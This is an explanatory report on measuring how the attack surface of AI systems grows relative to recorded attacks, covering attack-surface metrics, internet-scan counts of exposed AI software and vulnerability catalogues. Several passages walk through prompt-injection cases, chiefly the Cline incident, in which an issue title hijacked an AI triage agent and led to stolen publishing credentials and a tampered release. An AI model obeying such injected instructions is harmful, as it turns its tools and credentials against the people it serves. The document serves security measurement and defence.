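# Measuring how the security exposure of AI systems changes relative to observed attacks

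## What exposure, attacks and incidents are, and how they relate

The attack surface of an AI system is the set of all points at which an attacker could send data to the system, take data from it or control it. It grows with ordinary use, such as when a company lets its chatbot read email or puts a model behind a public web address. These changes add points of entry whether or not anyone ever attacks them. The number of confirmed attacks on AI systems is a separate quantity and is still small. Finding out whether the two grow together requires counting both in units that stay the same from year to year.

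Exposure is the opportunity for attack at a given time, measured in a stated unit such as reachable hosts, running agents or days that a flaw stays open. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) defines it more broadly, as the opportunity for harm. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use, whether or not anyone has. A recorded attack is one that somebody detected and entered in a source that others can read. An incident is an event that caused or nearly caused harm and meets the entry rules of a given database. Incidents and attacks overlap only in part. A chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice to an honest user can cause an incident without an attacker, and an attack that harms nobody may never become an incident.

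### From a reachable system to a public record

Cline is an open-source coding assistant. Its developers keep the code on GitHub, where anyone with an account can file an "issue", meaning a bug report or a request. On 21 December 2025 they added an AI agent, an AI system that uses tools to take actions, to sort these issues. The agent ran on Anthropic's model Claude inside GitHub's service for automated jobs, and it had broad privileges. From that day the agent was reachable, because anyone with a GitHub account could give it text to read by filing an issue.

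The agent was also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which text in a model's input makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. Khan's *Clinejection* dates the flaw from 21 December 2025 to 9 February 2026, so this one agent was exposed for fifty days.

Someone then attempted an attack. According to *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, an investigation of the case, the attacker found a security researcher's publicly visible test of the flaw before the researcher had chosen to publish it.

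The injected instructions gave the attacker access to the job that sorted issues. From there, the attacker used a poisoned cache (stored files that several of GitHub's automated jobs share) to reach the credentials for publishing Cline's releases. Cline's *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) reports that at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, an unauthorized party used a stolen token to publish a new version on npm, the registry from which JavaScript developers install packages. The only change was a script that also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent. By then, according to Khan's dates, the flaw in the sorting agent no longer existed, but Cline was still exposed because the token still worked.

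Detection followed the same day, when Cline withdrew the release and revoked the token. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* puts the window for affected installations at about eight hours, and *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) gives approximately 4,000 downloads within it. (Downloads and machines need not be the same number, despite the headline.)

The public record comes last. Rizwan's account appeared on 24 February, and the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI systems, has an entry on the case. In the entry's cautious wording, an unknown actor "reportedly" exploited prompt injection. The entry also includes Cline's statements that OpenClaw was not malicious and that the company found no evidence of exposed user data.

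At each step of this chain, some cases never reach the next. A reachable system may have no flaw, and a flaw can stay open for months without anyone trying to exploit it. Few people write up failed attempts, and a company that detects a successful one may not disclose it. Counts also depend on the unit. The Cline case can be counted as one agent, fifty days, about 4,000 downloads or one database entry, and a chart that switches between these units will show growth or decline that never happened.

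### The parts an attacker can use

The first part is the model's input, which is everything the model reads, including the user's message, web pages, retrieved documents, stored memories and tool results. The second is the serving software, which runs the model, passes it requests and returns its answers. This software has the same kinds of flaws as other software, and an attacker who breaks into it doesn't need to fool the model. The third is the set of connected tools that let the model act, for example by running a command or sending a message.

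Stored credentials determine how far those actions reach. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the attack surface of AI agents, points out that agents often hold tokens for mail, payment and cloud services. Overly broad permissions on those tokens make misuse more damaging. Finally, the supply chain consists of the packages, models and plug-ins that a system takes from others. The attack reached Cline's users this way when they installed an update, although they had never interacted with the agent that sorted issues.

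Researchers have studied some of these parts more than others. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) sorted 74 papers on threats to agents by point of entry. Tool responses had 24 papers, the most of any entry point specific to agents, while documents that the agent retrieves had 17 and messages between agents had 5. These counts reflect what researchers chose to examine and are weak evidence of which entry points attackers use.

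### Attack surface as a number

*Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces* (Howard, Pincus and Wing, 2003) proposed counting a system's opportunities for attack instead of its bugs or vulnerability reports. The method relied on an expert to pick and weight the features that attackers favour. *An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface* (Manadhata, Tan and colleagues, including Wing, 2007) replaced the expert's judgement with a procedure.

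The procedure begins with an inventory. Entry points are the routines of a program that receive data from outside, directly or by way of another routine, and exit points are the routines that send data out. Channels are the means of connection, such as network sockets. Untrusted data items are stored things, mostly files, that both the program and an attacker can read or write. Every item then gets a weight, its damage potential divided by the effort it costs the attacker. For a routine, damage potential depends on the privilege with which it runs; for a channel, on the protocol; for a data item, on its type. Effort depends on the access rights that the attacker must first acquire. The measurement is a triple of sums:

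attack surface = ⟨ Σ over entry and exit points, Σ over channels, Σ over data items ⟩ of (damage potential ÷ effort)

Manadhata and colleagues applied it to two mail servers, Courier and Cyrus. Courier used 74 files that only the administrator account could reach (effort 5), 13 open to logged-in users (effort 3) and 53 open to everyone (effort 1). With a damage potential of 1 for every file, its data score is 74/5 + 13/3 + 53/1 = 72.13. Cyrus scored 66.50. Courier had the smaller surface on channels (2.25 against 3.25) but the larger one on entry and exit points (522.00 against 383.60). (The terms printed for Courier's entry and exit points add up to about 474, which doesn't change the ranking.) Neither server has the smaller surface on all three measures. An administrator who fears an intruder gaining control of the machine would look at the entry points and choose Cyrus.

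The weights are a matter of judgement, and they can decide the result. In a comparison of two file-transfer programs, ProFTPD scored 349.7 and Wu-FTPD 444.6 when the team set the weights for privilege levels close together and those for access levels far apart. When the team set the privilege weights far apart and the access weights closer together, ProFTPD scored higher, with 1785.3 to Wu-FTPD's 1672.1.

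Manadhata and Wing (2011), in *A Formal Model for a System's Attack Surface*, restrict their attack surface metric to similar systems, such as two versions of one program or two programs that do the same job. They say a large attack surface implies that an attacker who finds a vulnerability will probably exploit it with less effort and do more damage, but they warn that it does not imply many vulnerabilities. The metric does not cover side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from traces such as timing.

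### When ordinary text can carry instructions

For the agent at Cline, the metric would count an issue title as a short string arriving through one entry point, which leaves out most of what made the title dangerous.

The 2007 method uses a data item's type to estimate the damage it can do, on the reasoning that a file can contain executable code and a registry entry cannot. This distinction no longer holds when a model treats text as instructions, because any string it reads may lead to a command. The damage a string can do then depends on the tools and credentials available to the model. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) accordingly treats each part of an agent as dual-use, so that adding capability directly enlarges the attack surface.

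Part of the old framework carries over to agents. It defines an indirect entry point as a routine that receives outside data through another routine. Every tool an agent can call fits that definition, because the model may pass it text from an outside source. Indirect entry points are therefore a large share of an agent's attack surface, but Manadhata and colleagues found no analysis tool that could identify them automatically, and they counted only some of them for their mail servers.

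Effort is even harder to measure. The metric equates it with access rights, and the only access needed to attack the Cline agent was a GitHub account. The rest of the attacker's work was finding wording that the model would follow. How much work that takes depends on the model, so it can change as soon as the operator switches models, even if every entry point and permission stays the same. *Risky-Bench* (2026), a set of safety tests for agents, defines an attack surface as an interface through which an adversary can influence an agent's behaviour, given some assumed level of access. This definition fits agents better, but it includes no weights, so it produces a list of interfaces rather than a number.

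### Why a record is not a measure of attacks

An attack surface describes one system. To get from many systems to the number of attacks in a public source takes four factors:

recorded attacks = exposure × attacks per unit of exposure × share detected × share reported

Mengesha and colleagues say that raw incident counts mix together the scale of deployment, the frequency of harm per unit of exposure, and how likely people are to observe and report that harm. The formula splits the last of these into detection and reporting, because victims who don't notice an attack need a different remedy from those who notice but don't report it. The "share reported" is a share of the detected attacks. The formula is true by definition, but it is difficult to use because an outsider usually sees only the left-hand side.

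Invented numbers show what can go wrong:

| | Year 1 | Year 2, if agents multiply | Year 2, if only monitoring improves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents in use | 1,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Attacks per agent | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Attacks | 20 | 80 | 20 |
| Share detected | 50% | 25% | 75% |
| Attacks detected | 10 | 20 | 15 |
| Share of those reported | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| Recorded attacks | 4 | 4 | 12 |

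In the middle column, attacks quadruple but the number of recorded incidents stays the same, because detection and reporting each fall by half (4 × 1 × ½ × ½ = 1). In the right-hand column, the number of recorded incidents triples only because detection and reporting increase.

The formula assumes that each record is one genuine attack, but the number of instances per entry varies enormously in incident databases. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The twelve matching entries for 2025 represented between 10,014 and 110,025 instances. The formula also assumes that the records for the period are complete. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a mean delay of 170 days between event and report for incidents with self-driving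 cars, so a count of these incidents for the latest half-year would be too low even if the data had no other flaws.

### Counts without exposure

A rise in recorded attacks on AI agents from 4 to 12 does not show whether a given agent is in more danger than last year. Danger to an agent is a rate, so measuring it requires a denominator as well as a count of attacks. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with crash reports in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*. A fleet that drives more miles has more chances to crash, so its crash count reflects the size of the fleet as well as the quality of the driving.

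Self-driving cars are a useful comparison because California requires companies that test them to report both collisions and miles driven. Abraham and colleagues compared those mandatory reports with the AI Incident Database, which draws on the news. Between January 2019 and February 2025, the database had 0 to 4 incidents a month, while the state reports had up to 22 collisions a month. The two series were barely correlated (0.123), and shifting one by up to six months to allow for slow reporting did little to change that. Some of that gap is to be expected, since minor collisions rarely make the news. Where mileage was available, the number of incidents in the database was flat while incidents per million miles fell. Abraham and colleagues take this as a sign that growing deployment, not growing risk, drove the count. The fall is not statistically significant (p = 0.274), so it supports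 the need to adjust incident counts for miles driven more than it supports the claim that the cars became safer.

Mengesha and colleagues note that for most kinds of AI harm, data on deployment and use do not exist or are not public. Internet scans can supply some of this data for attacks, but analysts still have to choose a unit for the attack rate, and their choice can change the result. Suppose the 1,000 agents in Year 1 read 100,000 outside texts and the 4,000 agents in Year 2 read 1.6 million. Attacks per agent stay at 0.02, but attacks per 10,000 texts fall from 2 to 0.5. An operator deciding whether to deploy one more agent needs the rate per agent, while an engineer designing a filter for incoming text needs the rate per text.

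### Attacks on AI, attacks with AI, and flaws found by AI

Before doing any of this arithmetic, we need to check that the events are of the right kind. An attack on an AI system has that system as its target, whereas an attack that uses AI has it as the attacker's tool and may target a hospital network with no AI in it. When a model finds a flaw in a web browser, there may be no attack at all, because the flaw already existed and the discovery adds it to the list of known flaws. Headlines mix these categories up, and some cases are easy to confuse. At Cline, the target and the software the attacker installed were both AI agents, but the event counts as one attack on an AI system because we sort by target.

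In its Global Threat Report, the security company CrowdStrike (2026) states that "AI-enabled adversaries" increased their activity by 89% in 2025. Its examples are a Russian-linked group whose malware used a language model for reconnaissance, a criminal group that used AI-generated scripts to steal credentials faster, and a North Korean-linked group that used AI-generated personas to place insiders in companies. In each example the attackers used AI as a tool, so the 89% figure does not belong in a series on attacks against AI systems.

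CrowdStrike's figure is a loose measure even of attacks that use AI, because it covers the activity of groups that use AI, and these groups may also attack without it. CrowdStrike's executive summary describes an increase in "attacks by AI-enabled adversaries", while Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly in the Last Year, Warns CrowdStrike* describes a near doubling of AI-enabled attacks, which is a different claim. The percentage alone also doesn't show whether the same groups did more or CrowdStrike classed more groups as users of AI.

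Some scholarly work also merges these measures. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) puts the 89% figure next to the Stanford AI Index's count of AI incidents, which rose from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025, under a heading about the acceleration of documented harm. That count covers many kinds of harm, and most of that harm doesn't require an attacker, so although both numbers rose, neither can confirm the other.

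One CrowdStrike figure comes closer to counting attacks on AI systems. In 2025, adversaries injected malicious prompts into generative AI tools at more than 90 organisations. The prompts made the tools generate commands for stealing credentials and cryptocurrency, so the AI was both a target and a means of attack. CrowdStrike does not give a count for 2024 or the number of organisations where it could have seen such an attack, so the figure can't be used to calculate a growth rate or a rate of attack.

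## Counting AI systems reachable from the internet

Calculating an attack rate requires a denominator. The easiest one to get is the number of machines that run AI software and answer anyone who contacts them, which internet scans can count. Many of the published counts come from Censys, a company that grew out of a University of Michigan research project and scans the internet continuously. In *Censys*, Durumeric, Clark and colleagues (2025) describe how the company's scanner works. They write as company staff, and Durumeric runs the company, so their comparisons with rival scanners call for some caution.

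### How a scan finds AI software

Every machine on the public internet has an address, and each address has about 65,000 numbered ports at which separate programs can listen. A scanner sends a connection request to an address and port and records whether anything replies. Censys sends about 26.5 million of these requests a second. It tries roughly 200 ports on every ordinary (IPv4) address each day, but a pass over all the ports takes about nine months, so it uses statistical models to predict where else services are likely to be. Durumeric and colleagues estimate that at any given time Censys finds 98% of the services on the ten busiest ports and 62% across all ports. It will therefore miss a larger share of the AI tools that operators move to unusual ports than of those left on their default ports.

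A reply to a scan shows only that something is at that address. The scanner must then identify the service's protocol, and Censys applies a protocol label only after completing that protocol's opening exchange. Skipping this check can inflate counts. Shodan, an older rival, listed 216,000 hosts as running CODESYS, a type of industrial control software, because it searched for replies containing the words "operating" and "system". When Durumeric and colleagues tested those hosts, about 2,600 were running CODESYS.

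The scanner identifies the product by comparing the reply with fingerprints, which are patterns such as a page title or a characteristic response. Censys has about 10,000 of them. *OpenClaw in the Wild* (Censys, 2026) searched for OpenClaw, the agent that the attacker in the Cline case installed on developers' machines, by looking for web pages titled "Moltbot Control" or "clawdbot Control". Both titles use earlier names of the product, which had just been renamed for the second time in a week. If a later version put the new name in the page title, the same query would miss it, and the count would fall as users updated.

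Then come duplicates and decoys. Some machines answer on every port with nearly identical fake services, and although they are a tiny share of hosts, they outnumber real services in a scan of all ports. Hosting companies can also inflate a count by copying one setup many times. Censys found 1,465 hosts with an open console for ARTEX, an AI-driven attack tool, but about 650 of them were in two blocks of identically configured hosting, as Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* (2026) reports. That left about 815 deployments that looked distinct. (ARTEX is a tool for attackers, so its hosts don't belong in a count of AI targets, but copied AI servers would inflate such a count in the same way.)

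Honeypots, decoy systems set up to attract and record attacks, are harder to remove from the counts because they are designed to look like real systems. The security blog CyberDesserts ran one that imitated exposed AI infrastructure on 13 services (*Inside the Scanners Hunting Exposed AI Infrastructure*, 2026). Within 72 hours, Censys had catalogued six of the services and Shodan one. The test shows that decoys inflate the counts, while delays in cataloguing new services lower them.

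The scanner can also record whether a service requires a login, but Censys does not try to get past one. Most of the OpenClaw instances it found in January 2026 were reachable but required a token to use, so the number of reachable instances is larger than the number a stranger could operate.

Many products include their version number in their replies. Analysts compare this number with the published range of versions that each flaw affects. A match indicates that the software is an affected version, but an attack may still fail because some flaws can be exploited only with a login or a particular setting.

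### The 2026 series

In October 2026, Censys (2026) announced that exposed AI infrastructure had grown 63% in nine months. Pogorelec (2026), in *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds*, gives the totals behind the percentage: 164,088 addresses in October 2025 and 267,915 in July 2026, across 44 products. To compare this with series that cover other periods, it helps to convert it to a monthly rate and a doubling time:

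monthly growth = (267,915 ÷ 164,088)^(1/9) − 1 ≈ 5.6%

doubling time = ln 2 ÷ ln 1.056 ≈ 13 months

Both results assume steady growth between the two dates. Two points can't show whether most of the increase came in one month or whether growth had already slowed by July.

Censys's count of AI systems may have risen because there were more systems or because Censys got better at finding them. Its count of exposed industrial control systems rose by only about 4% in two and a half years, and a general improvement in scanning would probably have raised it faster. Censys may still have improved at finding AI software specifically. CyberDesserts ran a decoy that received requests from Censys for addresses used by MCP servers, which offer tools or data to AI systems through the Model Context Protocol. CyberDesserts concluded that Censys was adding AI-specific requests to its standard sweep. New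 requests of this kind can find servers that have been running for months.

The largest product in the total is n8n, a workflow automation platform that people now use to connect AI agents to other services. It accounts for 113,926 hosts, or 43% of all the addresses. An n8n server that only copies web-form entries into a spreadsheet may look the same from outside as one that runs an agent with access to a company's mail. The n8n count is therefore an upper estimate of the number of n8n hosts that run AI systems, and a series that excludes n8n would be stricter.

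Of the n8n servers whose version is visible, 76.1% run a version within the affected range of at least one vulnerability scored 9.0 or higher on the usual ten-point severity scale. Sabin (2026), in *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks*, puts the number of affected servers at roughly 77,000, which implies that the version is visible for about 101,000 servers and not for about 13,000. The affected share of all exposed n8n servers is therefore between 68% and 79%, depending on how many of those 13,000 are also affected. Sabin adds that the findings don't establish whether the deployments are actually exploitable.

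Readers can't always work out what total such a percentage is based on. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports a SecurityScorecard scan that found 28,663 addresses with exposed OpenClaw panels, 12,812 instances open to remote code execution, and 63% of deployments "exploitable". But 12,812 is 45% of 28,663, so the 63% must use a different total or a broader definition of "exploitable".

### When the totals change and the trend does not

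An earlier preview by Censys (2026) counted about 183,000 addresses in October 2025 and over 294,000 in July 2026, across 43 tools. The annual report lowered the October figure by 10% and the July figure by 9%. These revisions raised the nine-month growth from 61% to 63% and left the doubling time at about 13 months.

Censys also revised a second count in the same preview, but that count changed differently. The original version, as covered by Cybersecurity Dive (2026), put the number of exposed industrial control systems at 138,000 in early 2026. On 27 August Censys announced that some of these hosts were probably not industrial devices and cut the figure to 134,000.

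| Count | Earlier level | Later level | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI software, preview | about 183,000 | about 294,000 | 61% |
| AI software, annual report | 164,088 | 267,915 | 63% |
| Industrial systems, first version | about 129,000 | about 138,000 | 7% |
| Industrial systems, corrected | about 129,000 | about 134,000 | 4% |

A 3% correction nearly halved the growth of the industrial series, while corrections three times as large barely changed that of the AI series. If a scanner overcounts by the same factor at both dates, the factor cancels when one total is divided by the other, which is roughly what happened with the AI totals. The industrial correction changed only the later total (at least after rounding). Industrial growth was also small, so a few thousand false devices made up much of it.

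It is less clear why the AI totals fell. The August note covers only the industrial correction, and neither Sabin nor Pogorelec mentions the earlier AI totals. Late-arriving data is an unlikely cause because it would raise the counts. Censys did not simply shorten its product list, which grew from 43 to 44, though it may have swapped one product for another. Stricter fingerprints or better removal of duplicates would explain both the size of the cut and why it affected both July and October, but this is a guess. Until Censys gives a reason, the lower totals are better treated as a new version of the series than as proof that the first version was wrong by exactly a tenth.

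Mixing figures from different editions can distort the growth shown in a chart. Censys's preview gives 183,000 for October 2025 and 294,000 for the following July, while its annual report gives 164,088 and 267,915 for the same months. Combining the preview's October figure with the annual report's July figure shows a rise of 46%, and the opposite combination shows a rise of 79%.

Cybersecurity Dive dates the 294,000 figure to "early 2026", but that was the date of the industrial count, and the nine months in the preview run to July. A reader who took "early 2026" to mean February would calculate monthly growth of 12.6% instead of 5.4%.

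Recounting from stored scan data can avoid some of these breaks. Durumeric and colleagues explain that Censys stores each host's history and identifies its software when someone queries the data, not during the scan. Analysts can therefore apply a new fingerprint to old records, provided the scanner collected the reply that the fingerprint needs. If identifying a product requires a special request that Censys began sending only in 2026, analysts cannot use older records to count the servers running that product in 2025.

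### How one new product can carry the total

The products inside a total rarely grow at the same rate. In the preview, exposure of Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, rose by 169% in nine months, while exposure of LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests to many commercial models, rose by 97%. At these rates, exposure doubles in about six months for Langflow and nine for LiteLLM, compared with 13 for the total. Attackers have exploited flaws in both products.

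OpenClaw is the extreme case because its count started from zero. Its first release with a control panel came out on 5 January 2026. Censys found two exposed panels on 11 January, 21,639 on 31 January and 85,478 on 7 April. The doubling time depends almost entirely on the start date used. The count doubled every day and a half between 11 and 31 January, and about every 33 days between 31 January and 7 April.

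Sabin cites a lower figure from the annual report, more than 54,000 panels, but gives no date for it. If it is from July, like the total, OpenClaw's exposure had dropped by more than a third since April, and a series with counts only from October and July would miss the peak. A change of fingerprint could also produce the same drop in the count.

Neither Sabin nor Pogorelec says whether OpenClaw is one of the 44 products. Pogorelec gives it as an example right after describing the growth in those products, which suggests that it is, but this is uncertain and matters a great deal. The table is based on the assumptions that the 54,000 is a July figure and that none of these addresses ran another of the counted products.

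| Reading of the total | October 2025 | July 2026 | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 164,088 | 267,915 | 63% | 13 months |
| OpenClaw was inside; take it out | 164,088 | about 214,000 | 30% | 24 months |
| OpenClaw was outside; add it | 164,088 | about 322,000 | 96% | 9 months |

On the middle reading, a product that did not have a control panel until January accounts for just over half of the increase. The software that already existed in October 2025 would be spreading at about half the pace implied by the headline figure. Adding up the published product counts can't confirm this or rule it out, because one address can run several products but is counted only once in the total.

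A count of reachable AI systems can add new products as they appear or include only products that existed at the start, and both methods are valid. The first measures how much AI software of any kind is reachable, which is what an attacker looking for targets would care about. The second measures whether operators are exposing more of the same software, but it will miss much of the new software, which may soon be most of what is reachable. Publishing both series shows how much of the growth comes from new products.

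### Snapshot and cumulative counts

A snapshot count is the number of systems seen at one moment, and a cumulative count is the number of different systems seen over a period. The cumulative count can be several times larger for the same software. The two are easily confused, as with counts of Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own hardware.

CyberDesserts compared Shodan and Censys on 11 May 2026 and arrived at 25,000 to 30,000 publicly exposed Ollama deployments. A joint study by the security company SentinelOne and Censys gave about 175,000 hosts. Read as two snapshots, these figures would mean that more than 80% of exposed Ollama servers had vanished or were yet to appear, depending on which came first. Turnover is a simpler explanation, provided that the larger figure counts every host seen over a long period. If the number of hosts online stays level while individual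 hosts come and go, then:

cumulative count ≈ snapshot count × (1 + length of period ÷ average stay)

A snapshot of 27,500 hosts is consistent with a cumulative count of 175,000 if the counting period was about 5.4 times as long as the average host stayed visible at its address. For a period of 300 days, that average stay would be about 56 days, which is plausible for hobby projects and rented cloud machines. For a period of one week, it would be little more than a day, and a difference in fingerprints would be the more likely explanation for the gap between the counts. Any chart that shows either count should therefore state the length of the observation window.

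Part of the turnover is only apparent, because many internet providers periodically give a customer's machine a new address and cloud services start and stop machines automatically. An Ollama server on a home connection that changes address every month would be counted about ten times in a cumulative count of addresses over 300 days, but once in a snapshot.

Some scanners' totals also mix the two kinds of count unintentionally, because they include old records of services that have since gone offline. When Durumeric and colleagues checked a sample from ZoomEye, a Chinese scanner, only 10% of the listed services still answered, reducing its self-reported 3.5 billion services to an estimated 346 million. The share was 68% for Shodan and 92% for Censys, which checks each address at least daily and removes a service 72 hours after it first fails to respond. Scanners with different deletion rules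 can show different trends even when they find the same new hosts.

Snapshots are usually a better starting point than cumulative counts for comparing exposure with attacks, because they can be converted into time at risk. If repeated snapshots show about 27,500 Ollama hosts online throughout a 30-day month, total exposure is about 825,000 host-days, and an analyst can divide the number of attacks recorded that month by this figure. A cumulative count is the number of addresses exposed at least once. It is useful for notifying owners, but it makes a poor denominator because a host online for an hour counts as much as one online all year.

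### Counts of MCP servers

MCP servers are hard to count. Backlist's *Censys found 12,520 exposed MCP servers* (2026), an entry in a daily news digest, reports on a May 2026 Censys scan that found 12,520 servers on 8,758 addresses, with no credentials required to connect. Counting servers instead of addresses makes the figure 43% higher.

In a narrower count, Trend Micro's business unit TrendAI found more than 23,000 exposed LiteLLM gateways, of which more than 3,000 had MCP switched on, according to Voice&Data's *AI infrastructure opens new gateways to cloud compromise*. Some of these gateways may be among the 12,520 servers that Censys found, while others may ask for a login or give replies that the Censys fingerprint doesn't recognise. The difference between 12,520 and 3,000 therefore doesn't measure growth or decline, and adding the two could count some machines twice.

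CyberDesserts found little MCP infrastructure in the scanners' indexes and attributed this partly to developers implementing the protocol inconsistently, which leaves no stable fingerprint to search for. For now, 12,520 is best read as the number of servers that one method could recognise in one month. A higher count later would show growth only if it came from the same requests and the same fingerprint. For software without a stable fingerprint, CyberDesserts recommends relying on agreement between scanners rather than on any single headline number. Comparing scanners helps catch errors specific to one of them, but not errors they share because they look for the same page title.

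### Systems that scans do not reach

Censys does not scan devices behind network address translation, which lets many machines on a home or office network share one public address. None of the figures above therefore include internal chatbots that read a company's documents. Finding those requires an inventory made from inside the organisation.

Scans miss some exposed software because of how it connects to the internet. Many OpenClaw users reportedly reach their agents through tunnels run by the network company Cloudflare, and Censys knows of no authoritative count of these users. CyberDesserts suspects that vLLM, a program for serving models at scale, looks rare in scans because operators usually put it behind another server that takes the requests. Scans will find a larger share of hobbyists' direct installations than of professional ones, so if operators become more careful, a scan count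 can fall while the number of AI systems in use grows.

Internet scans also miss most agents on laptops. Sources disagree on whether OpenClaw is reachable from other machines by default. Censys says that it listens only on the local machine, while SiliconANGLE says that it accepts connections from every network. The two may have looked at different versions or installation methods. If the default is local-only, a panel is exposed only when somebody chooses to expose it, and exposed panels are probably a small fraction of all installations. If the default is open, exposure would follow adoption much more closely.

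Hosted services cause a larger gap. When thousands of companies use agents that run on a provider's platform, a scan may find only the provider's web address, or nothing it can classify as an AI product. The sorting agent at Cline had no port of its own, so a count of addresses would have missed it for all fifty days it was exposed. Because prompt injection travels through email, web pages and documents, such systems may be the most open to it, yet scans provide almost no information about how fast their number is growing.

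A count of addresses also gives every system the same weight. Emily Austin, a researcher at Censys and co-author of the annual report, told Sabin that these tools "talk to some really sensitive systems", but the count of 267,915 doesn't distinguish the tools that do from those that don't. Rapid7, a security company, instead examined the code of working MCP servers to see what they allow an AI system to do. Arbitrary code execution was the rarest capability it found, while fetching web pages, querying databases and reading or writing files were common. Most servers posed little risk on their own, but the risk grew when an agent could combine them, for example by fetching a web page and writing its contents to disk. The study covered code repositories, so it doesn't show how many of the servers were reachable. Combining the two approaches would mean asking each reachable server for its list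 of tools, which many MCP servers provide on request, and separately counting the servers that can write files or run commands.

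## Counting disclosed and exploited flaws in AI software

A scan can show that an n8n server runs a flawed version only because someone found the flaw, reported it and published the affected versions. Public catalogues collect these reports, and a few list the flaws that attackers have used. Each entry is a flaw in a product, not a server or a victim, so a flaw has one entry whether attackers use it once or a million times.

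### How a flaw becomes a CVE and then a KEV

The main public catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), gives each disclosed vulnerability an identifier such as CVE-2026-5027. Whoever finds a flaw decides whether to report it, publish it or keep it. If a report comes in, an organisation called a CVE Numbering Authority decides whether it describes a vulnerability and, if so, publishes a record. Some numbering authorities are software makers, and others are security companies that cover other people's products. The US National Vulnerability Database then analyses each record and adds details such as a severity score, often late. *State of Exploitation* (Garrity, 2025) found that 26.9% of the flaws newly known to be exploited in the first half of 2025 were still waiting for that analysis.

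A known exploited vulnerability (KEV) is a CVE that a catalogue's maintainer has listed on evidence that attackers have used it. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) runs one catalogue, and VulnCheck, a company that sells information about exploits, runs a larger one. *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that in 2025 CISA added 245 KEVs from 99 vendors and VulnCheck added 884 from 518. Garrity works for VulnCheck, so he is comparing his employer's product with a rival. He describes most of CISA's entries as high-impact flaws in products that federal agencies use widely. VulnCheck monitors more than 500 sources and also covers obscure products.

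The two decisions don't always come in that order. In June 2025, VulnCheck reviewed attack data from ShadowServer, an organisation that monitors the internet for malicious activity, and found more than 30 flaws that attackers were already using but that had no CVE. VulnCheck is a numbering authority, so it issued the identifiers and then counted the flaws as KEVs. In the same half-year, it began taking evidence from CrowdSec, another monitoring network. The monthly chart in VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) shows 165 new KEVs for June 2025, against an average of about 65 for the other months of that year. Much of that peak probably comes from the new identifiers and the new source, and little from an increase in attacks.

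### Weaknesses that never get a CVE

A CVE usually describes a flaw in a particular product and lists the versions users should replace. Prompt injection in a hosted chatbot fits this format badly because users have no version to update, and the provider can change the model or a filter without announcing it. The weakness is also hard to attribute to one product, because any model that reads outside text may follow instructions in it.

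A provider could still request a CVE, but it has little reason to when customers have nothing to install. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that Google's threat researchers observed that cloud providers often fix flaws found by AI tools without requesting identifiers. The researchers were discussing cloud services in general, but hosted AI services work the same way. The Cline case is even harder to catalogue because the flaw in the sorting agent came from how one project had set up an automated job that nobody else had installed.

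Prompt injection is more likely to appear in CVE data when it leads to a flaw in ordinary software. Flowise and Langflow, two tools for building AI agents, let users add components that run code. Attackers can reach those components through prompt injection or a specially written workflow file. Either way, the developer has a specific component to fix and a version number to publish.

Even for flaws that have CVEs, the catalogue is a poor guide to how many involve prompt injection. *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, a TrendAI study by Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues, ranks the most common types of flaw in AI software. The top ten are familiar weaknesses such as cross-site scripting (planting code in a web page that other people open) and missing authorisation checks, but only 664 of the 6,086 CVEs in the data had a recorded type. The security company Kaspersky has the same difficulty.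 Its *Exploits and vulnerabilities in Q2 2026* (2026) lists "undetermined" as the most common type for AI tools in every quarter since the start of 2025.

CVE counts mostly cover flaws in the software that serves a model and the tools connected to it. They are almost useless for measuring the model's own tendency to follow instructions in the content it reads.

### Three counts of flaws in AI software

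Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), published on 30 September, is the most recent of the large counts. The group tracked 2,076 vulnerabilities in AI-related software between January 2025 and August 2026, of which more than 1,500 became public in 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) gives the two largest categories for 2026. Agent orchestration frameworks, which connect models to tools and to other models, had 782 vulnerabilities. Serving software, such as Ollama and vLLM, had 212. Nearly a quarter of the serving flaws involved either interfaces that required no login or server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server send requests to systems the attacker can't reach directly.

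Subtracting the 2026 figure from the total leaves fewer than 576 flaws for 2025, while Girnus and colleagues counted 2,130 for the same year. Kaspersky's *The number of vulnerabilities within AI services surged tenfold* (2026) gives 935 for the second quarter of 2026, ten times the number in the last quarter of 2025, which implies about 94 for that earlier quarter.

| Count | Coverage | 2025 | 2026 |
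|---|---|---|---|
| Google | AI-related software | under 576 | over 1,500 in eight months |
| TrendAI | Eight categories, including graphics processors and their drivers | 2,130 | 2,800 to 3,600 (forecast for the year) |
| Kaspersky | AI services, tools and plug-ins, from three databases | about 94 in the last quarter | 935 in the second quarter |

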